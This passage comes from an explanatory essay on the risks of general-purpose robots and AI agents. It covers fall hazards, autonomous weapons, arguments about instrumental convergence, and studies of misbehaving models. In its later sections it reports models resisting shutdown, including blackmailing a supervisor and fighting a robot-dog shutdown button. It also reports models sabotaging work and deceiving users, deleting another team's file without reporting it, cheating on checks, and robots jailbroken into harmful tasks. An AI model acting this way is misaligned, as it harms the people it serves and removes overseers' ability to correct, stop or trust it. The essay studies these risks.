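so it needs more than three times the energy. A robot twice the size needs 2³ = 8 times as much.

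Gravity adds to the problem, because a taller robot also has further to fall. Doubling its size makes it eight times as heavy and doubles the distance its centre of mass drops, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules,

about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from a height of 5.6 metres. The floor and the robot would absorb much of this, but an old person or a small child underneath could still die.

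Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He was once too close to a Digit humanoid when it fell, and has not dared go near a walking one since. He expects that nobody will certify humanoids to work among people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk.

His scaling argument assumes that a bigger robot has the same proportions and materials. Makers can avoid some of the danger by using lighter parts. Neo, a household humanoid made by 1X, is about 1.7 metres tall but weighs only about 30 kilograms, so it would release less than half as much energy in a fall as the 70-kilogram robot. Makers can also replace the legs with a wheeled base, as Brooks expects many of them to do.

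Existing safety standards don't suit walking robots well. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes most machines safer, but it can make a walking robot collapse on the person who pressed the button. The main American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, follows the international standard ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization began drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively, and its standards usually take about three years. Its standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, before companies were selling humanoids for the home. Suresh and colleagues note that robot safety standards still focus mainly on manufacturing, although robots are spreading through service industries.

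For now, companies can put a fence around a humanoid, as they do with other industrial robots. That protects staff but gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can work wherever people do.

### Robots that follow dangerous instructions

A robot with perfect balance could still hurt someone by following an instruction. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot would have to know that water that feels pleasant to a young adult can scald someone with fragile skin.

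In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat various people and whether various tasks were acceptable and feasible. Every model showed discrimination and approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several accepted a robot brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. One proposed that a robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

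The models in that study only answered questions. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Sheng Yin and colleagues tested AI agents that had to plan and carry out household tasks in a simulator. Many of the 750 tasks were hazardous, and even the most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that the researchers described in detail.

Newer models are much better at recognising dangerous requests, but the Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Such a model might refuse a request to scald someone but still do so by accident because it failed to notice that the bath was steaming.

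### When every robot has the same flaw

A mistake in a robot's software can affect every robot that runs it, whereas a person who drives badly endangers the people nearby. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June after at least 13 incidents in which one drove into a freeway construction zone. The regulator said all the recalled cars had the same fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November Waymo issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

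Suppose a city has 4,000 robots, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each day. If the breakdowns are independent, about four robots stop working each day, and a small repair crew can deal with them. Now suppose the robots share a flaw that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of disabling all of them. The average is still four breakdowns a day, but on most days there are none, and about once every three years all 4,000 robots stop at once, which would be an emergency if they were carrying patients or directing traffic.

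Shared software also lets a company fix every robot quickly, if the fix works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a fix that may not have worked. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company told the regulator, NHTSA, that it had finished installing new software by 17 November 2025. NHTSA says that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, and in November 2026 it began examining whether the fix had worked. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

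An attacker could exploit a shared flaw in many machines at once. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep on a highway from miles away. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar weakness in robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, which could let one hijacked robot take over others nearby. People can also manipulate the AI model that controls a robot. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) tested three AI-driven systems, including a commercial robot dog, and got all of them to accept every harmful task it tried.

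If an attacker took over a million household humanoids, and one in a hundred killed one person before people could stop it, 10,000 people would die. That would be a catastrophe, but today's humanoids are too few and too clumsy for such an attack.

Cars are heavier, faster and far more numerous than general-purpose robots, so they are a better target for hackers planning a mass attack. Researchers showed more than a decade ago that cars could be hacked, but no mass attack using hacked cars is known. Such an attack may be harder than the demonstrations suggest, or attackers may have easier ways to kill people.

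Jenkins and Peseri argued in Robohub that developers should deal with hacking while they are designing a system. For household robots, that could mean motors too weak to crush anyone and a stop button that no software can override. Companies could also install each update on a few robots first. These measures cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, but a company under pressure to sell cheap robots quickly may skip them unless the law requires them.

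### How much do weapons decide for themselves?

Drones kill large numbers of people in Ukraine and, by many estimates, cause most of the casualties. Usually a pilot watches a video feed, chooses a target and steers the drone into it. Jamming can cut the pilot's connection, so both sides have added software that tracks the chosen target and flies the last part of the route without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

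Ground robots carry supplies, collect wounded soldiers and sometimes fire machine guns, generally by remote control. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, which soldiers operated from a distance.

Some weapons already select their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Radars are easier to identify than fighters, though, because they give off a distinctive signal, while fighters may look much like civilians. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own. Campaigners cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed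 forces have used drones that can strike independently, but so far only in a few instances.

### Could killing become cheap?

Mass killing has usually needed many people to carry it out. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least half a million died. The organisers had to recruit, threaten or persuade all of them. Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons would remove this need because a few people could launch any number of them, so he regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction.

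Suppose an army has a million small drones and 1,000 pilots who can each carry out ten attacks a day. It would take

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10) = 100 days

to use all the drones. If the drones could find their own targets, the army could use them as fast as its crews could launch them. At $500 each, a million drones would cost $500 million, about as much as five or six modern fighter jets. If one in ten killed somebody, 100,000 people would die. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024, so an army could obtain that many.

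Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons could save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they wouldn't shoot out of fear or revenge and could take risks to identify a target. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might not react in time. Military planners also argue that an army without autonomous drones would lose to an enemy that could jam its remotely piloted ones.

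Arkin's argument may well be right for armies that want to obey the law, but it doesn't apply to a commander who wants to kill civilians. Software that can distinguish a soldier from a child could also help a murderer pick out people of a particular age or ethnic group. An autocrat could also value obedience in robot police.

The practical difficulties are a better reason to doubt the estimate of 100,000 deaths. Small drones have a short range and carry little explosive, and nets, guns and solid walls stop many of them. Governments can already kill huge numbers of people with artillery, bombs or hunger. Autonomous weapons would make the most difference to a government or armed group that had money and drones but too few soldiers willing to carry out a massacre.

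International humanitarian law requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Some governments and lawyers argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, but a court may struggle to convict a commander who could not foresee what such a weapon would do. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and restricting the rest. These rules would solve part of this problem, though a leader already planning a massacre would have little reason to obey them.

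### The UN talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules in 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on them.

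The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to do so. ABC News reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which leaves open whether it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and campaigners also accused the United States of resisting stronger language.

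Countries that want a ban could negotiate one among themselves, as they did with landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention produced only limited restrictions. That treaty led many governments to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries that border Russia have recently decided to leave. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

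A massacre with autonomous weapons is technically possible in the next ten years. It would not require the dexterous hands that humanoids lack, since a drone only has to reach its target. It is unlikely in any given year, because someone would have to order it and get past the victims' defences. But if it happened, the claim that general-purpose robots will not be catastrophic would be wrong, even though the robots had followed their orders.

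## Why might a machine seek power, and why might it not?

A commander can use robots to carry out a massacre even if the robots have no aims of their own. The moderate claim also includes a prediction about machines that do pursue aims, which is that they will not try to rule over people. Those who make this prediction usually argue that machines lack the instincts that lead animals to compete for dominance. Their opponents mostly agree about the instincts, but think a machine could seek power without them, as a means to some ordinary goal. (A machine's "goal" here is the result that it selects its actions to bring about, whether or not it feels anything.)

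### Elephants, orangutans and narrow tools

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

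Zador and LeCun conclude, partly from the behavior of other intelligent animals, that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though competing males occasionally fight. Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but expect the robots to "remain under our command".

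Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why only the males fight for rank. But an animal can take control of something without caring about rank. A female elephant may push other animals away from a waterhole during a drought because she needs the water.

Rodney Brooks went further and denied that machines had intentions at all. The Robot Report quotes him as calling AI systems "very narrow tools" without even the intentions of an insect. He reasoned that a malevolent machine would need both intent and an understanding of human goals and behaviour, and that deep learning provided no intent.

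Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a similar objection about chess programs. A chess program searches through possible moves, and stopping someone from unplugging the computer isn't a chess move. More computing power would help the program find better moves, but would never lead it to defend its power supply.

### Do these premises hold for the agents of 2026?

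AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, but developers train language models on huge amounts of text by people, who did evolve and who often write about ambition and the fear of death. A model can learn from this text how people behave when threatened, even if it has no instincts of its own. Developers then reward models for completing tasks, which could also encourage the models to remove whatever gets in the way.

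AI systems are no longer just narrow tools. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers turn a language model into an agent. The user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results so that the model can adjust the plan. Such an agent doesn't need intentions like a person's to choose actions that lead to a result, though philosophers can still dispute whether it really intends anything. Current models can also describe human motives well.

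The objection about chess programs still holds for those programs, but an agent that can run commands on a computer can take a much wider range of actions, which may include changing the software that is supposed to stop it.

Zador and LeCun also assume that intelligence will serve "whatever goals we set for it". Developers can't simply write a goal into a neural network. They reward behaviour that seems to reflect the goal, and the network may learn something else. The result can be misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent that earned rewards when it could see no unwatered tomatoes, and so learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to collect keys as well as to open chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored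 the chests.

These systems were simple and their mistakes were harmless, but they show that people can choose one goal and get a machine that pursues another.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell agrees that machines have no inborn wish to survive. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he calls Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". His example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. Its reasoning could go as follows:

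1. The robot compares plans by how likely each is to result in coffee.
2. It predicts that it will fetch no coffee if someone switches it off on the way.
3. Disabling the off switch would remove that risk.
4. If disabling the switch costs less than the risk it removes, the robot disables it.

None of these steps requires fear, pride or a wish to dominate. The same reasoning applies to a robot that plants trees or looks for a cure for cancer.

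The fourth step depends on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off, and a 1 per cent chance that tampering with the switch will make it spoil the coffee. Tampering raises the robot's chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent. If the chance of an interruption were only 0.5 per cent, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave an early general version of the argument. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) warned that even a chess robot, if carelessly designed, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection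 to the point that a machine can't play good chess while it is off. He recalled that audience members at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to pursue their goals consistently because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle, spending time and money without ending up better off. A machine able to improve itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. If it removed them all, it would behave like the ideal agent of economic theory, which always chooses the action with the best expected result.

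*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, among which Bostrom lists survival, keeping their current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

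Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because an action can help with most human goals without anyone having an urge to do it. Filling out a tax return, for example, prevents trouble with the authorities. He also attached conditions to his thesis. Software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, and an agent with powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by gathering more resources. But he thought a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and that people could be both resources and threats.

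### A robot that benefits from its off switch

Russell proposes avoiding this by building robots that aim to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those values are. Such a robot would benefit from keeping its off switch, because a person would use the switch to prevent a mistake.

Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

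0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it leaves the switch alone and she stops the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does better by letting her decide. But if the robot were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing from her supervision. And if a toddler pressed the switch at random half the time, leaving the switch working would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to disable it. Russell's proposal therefore works only if the robot remains uncertain about the plan and the person's judgement is useful.

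### The power-seeking theorem

The coffee robot is only one example, and a sceptic could reply with a robot whose goal gives it no reason to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to establish what most goals would favour. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the greatest possible reward.

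A hypothetical robot must choose between two doors. The first leads to a cupboard where it will stay switched off for good. The second keeps it running and lets it settle later in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. The robot cares only about where it ends up. We don't know how much it values each place, so we draw the four values independently from the same distribution, with no ties.

Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest value. The cupboard is therefore best one time in four, and the second door is the better choice with probability

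3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

If there were 99 places behind the second door, that door would be the better choice 99 times in a hundred. Staying on is usually better because more of the possible destinations require it, even though the robot does not value its survival in any of these cases.

Turner and colleagues' proof counts the ways a robot's values can be rearranged, so it doesn't depend on drawing them at random. Suppose a robot values the cupboard, where it is switched off, at 10, the kitchen at 5, the garden at 2 and the garage at 1. It does best switched off. Those four values can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and the 10 falls on the cupboard in only 6. In the other 18, the robot does best by staying on. The theorem extends this kind of count to any set of values, in worlds where the larger group of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

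Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each place's value is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the cupboard is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three other places is worth 3/4. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve goals, which is broader than power over other people.

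The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that staying alive is the better choice under most ways of assigning rewards to these states, even though most of those ways look nothing like the game's real scoring.

Even in such simple worlds, more power isn't always the better choice. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a case where one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time.

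### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorem applies to agents that always make the best choice, and nobody trains an agent that good. A real robot sees only part of its surroundings, and its network has learned from a limited set of examples. It may repeat behaviour that earned rewards in training without working out how to maximise anything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too.

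Training also doesn't produce goals by shuffling values at random. Thorstad, a philosopher, gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, most of the 24 arrangements for the robot may be ones that its developers would never produce.

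This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it is less reassuring if training leaves the relevant part of a goal undetermined. If a coffee robot never had access to its off switch in training, the goals "fetch coffee" and "fetch coffee unless someone stops me" would earn the same rewards, so it could learn either one. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and proved that under certain conditions it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result still depends on how likely training is to produce each of those goals.

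Thorstad's cleverest objection is about counting. Suppose we replace the cupboard with "Dreamland", a place that the robot can never leave but where it can choose among 100 harmless activities, such as different ways of counting sheep. If we draw a value for each activity in the same way, Dreamland contains the best outcome with probability

100 ÷ 103 ≈ 0.97.

So the same counting argument implies that engineers could make most robots safe by offering them many sheep to choose from. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all those activities as much the same, it is also doubtful that shutdown is unattractive just because the model represents it as a single state.

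Dreamland is a much weaker objection to Russell's argument. The coffee robot has no use for Dreamland, because nothing it does there will bring anyone coffee. Its reason to stay switched on is its task in the world, and doesn't depend on the number of states in a diagram. Russell's argument is therefore more convincing than the theorem for an agent with such a task, although it doesn't establish how common these agents will be or how far they will go.

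### Keeping options open and taking over

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and finds only three biases. The machine will tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its goals and to prefer choices that lead to more choices. In one example, a machine can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and it values them at random, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

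But a preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for survival. Gallow imagines a machine that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a machine with random goals is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Killing or controlling people might also reduce a machine's options, since other agents create situations in which it has to choose. Gallow adds that a machine can be biased towards an action and still be unlikely to take it. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either.

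Other philosophers dispute parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue something it still wants. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal.

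Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants.

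An example based on one of his proofs shows why. It has four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
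|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent should choose the first position and the other agent should choose the second, so no single ranking of the positions by power predicts both choices.

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because being able to bring about almost any outcome makes nearly every goal easier to achieve. Tarsney therefore thinks that most agents that maximise expected results would have reason to seek near-absolute power, unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. He expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative about machines with strong rivals, which even the most powerful people have now.

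A machine can also have power without people having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion for the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without having taken it from the others. This no longer holds when the friends want different toppings and refuse to give way. Turner and colleagues speculate that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

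Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, and he likes getting paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence against Gallow, concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its strength isn't enough to make a prediction.

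People are an imperfect comparison, however, because very few have ever had a realistic chance of ruling the world. Most have scruples and want a quiet life, but their restraint is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do. It would be reassuring if such an agent also had scruples, but that depends on its training.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the most careful attempt to connect these ideas to a catastrophe. Its argument does not depend on agents that maximise a mathematical function, a sudden leap in AI abilities, or one actor coming to dominate the world, so it avoids some objections to Omohundro's ideal agent and to the power-seeking theorem.

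Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The first step concerns AI agents that can plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at work that brings power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, military strategy and persuasion among Carlsmith's examples of such work.

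| Step | Probability | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | Brooks, at least on timing |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | None of the critics discussed here |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Thorstad; Russell, if developers change their methods |
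| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | Zador and LeCun, Gallow, Thorstad |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | Anyone who expects machines to keep depending on people |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A few philosophers who might welcome machine successors |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

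or about one chance in twenty. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Either figure would still leave humanity in control by 2070 as the likelier outcome, and neither is a forecast for the next ten years.

Much of the disagreement is about the third and fourth steps. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might put their probabilities at 10 and 20 per cent, which would reduce the overall probability to about 0.4 per cent. Someone who put them at 80 and 90 per cent would get about 14 per cent with the other figures unchanged.

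Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned, but a machine that gave slightly too much weight to green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. A catastrophe requires a machine that gives far too little weight to people's loss of control, and he thinks more capable models are less likely to make such crude mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

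That answer is evidence against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand a request. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if told to stop before finishing a long task, because a machine, like a person, may know the right answer to a moral question and not act on it.

Thorstad also sets a higher standard than Carlsmith needs to meet. He asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some misaligned agents seek it in high-impact ways. If a hundred different agents each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be

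1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A machine that tried to take power might still fail. Acting alone, it would have to overcome people, other AI systems and its own need for electricity and repairs. Instrumental convergence is a good reason for defenders of the moderate view to give up their flat "never", but their prediction about the next ten years could still be right if no machine gets a realistic chance of taking control.

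## How do today's AI systems behave when their goals are threatened?

Instrumental convergence predicts that a capable agent will often resist shutdown, and since 2025 researchers have tested this on real AI systems. Most of these systems had no body, and read emails, wrote code and ran commands on a computer while someone threatened to switch them off or change their goals. The results are still relevant to robots because developers now use the same general-purpose models to control them, and a model that ignores instructions in computer tasks may also ignore them in physical ones. The results are much less relevant to robots that run only a specialised vision-language-action model, which outputs movements and can't send emails.

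### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the emails of a fictional company. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the version that drew the most attention. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a later post, which MarketNews republished, Anthropic reported a highest blackmail rate of 96 per cent of trials, for Claude Opus 4.

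Anthropic also varied the pressure on the models. In some versions the company was going to replace the model, and in others it adopted a strategy that conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either pressure alone led some models to do harmful things, so a model could misbehave even when its survival wasn't at stake. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. As with Stuart Russell's coffee robot, the harmful act was a means to some other goal.

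### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in which they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

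The models had a task to finish and had not been told that shutdown took priority. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model out so that a more capable system could replace it. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing this. More likely, the models were trying to finish the maths and had misjudged which instruction took priority. That explanation doesn't work for the blackmail,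 because blackmail isn't part of an office assistant's job under any reading of its instructions.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, also from Palisade Research, describes a test in which a language model patrolled a room by controlling a robot dog, using pictures from the dog's camera to steer. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

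Three resistances in only ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. The experiment still shows that a model can resist shutdown while running a real robot, and it strengthens the case for a stop button that no software can override.

### What newer models did

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in its test. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company achieved this partly by training the models on documents that explain its principles and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably under stress. Training worked better when it combined explanations of the principles with examples of good behaviour than when it used examples alone.

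There are two reasons to discount the perfect score. First, Anthropic warns that training a model on situations very similar to the test can suppress blackmail there without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Second, when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model's responses had often mentioned being in a test. Anthropic explained that "we do not trust it to be representative" of what the model would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

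Other tests in 2026 found different kinds of misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Anthropic's 2025 study, describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower is acting on its own judgement rather than its user's, even if some people would applaud it. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. Self-preservation can't easily explain this, since the chatbots were not facing deletion themselves.

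Starlight (2026) writes in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer models also express less reluctance about their own retirement. Starlight objects to the way companies retire models and suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their makers. A model's statements about its retirement are weak evidence either way, because developers can train it to write something else.

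### How often do agents cheat?

Shutdown tests involve unusual situations, but an agent can cheat on any task that someone checks. In what researchers call reward hacking, an AI system exploits a flaw in the checking to get a good score without doing the work properly.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

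| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even 0.8 per cent adds up. If an agent had that chance of cheating on each of 100 independent tasks, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be

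1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Most everyday tasks probably offer less opportunity to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the real figure may be lower.

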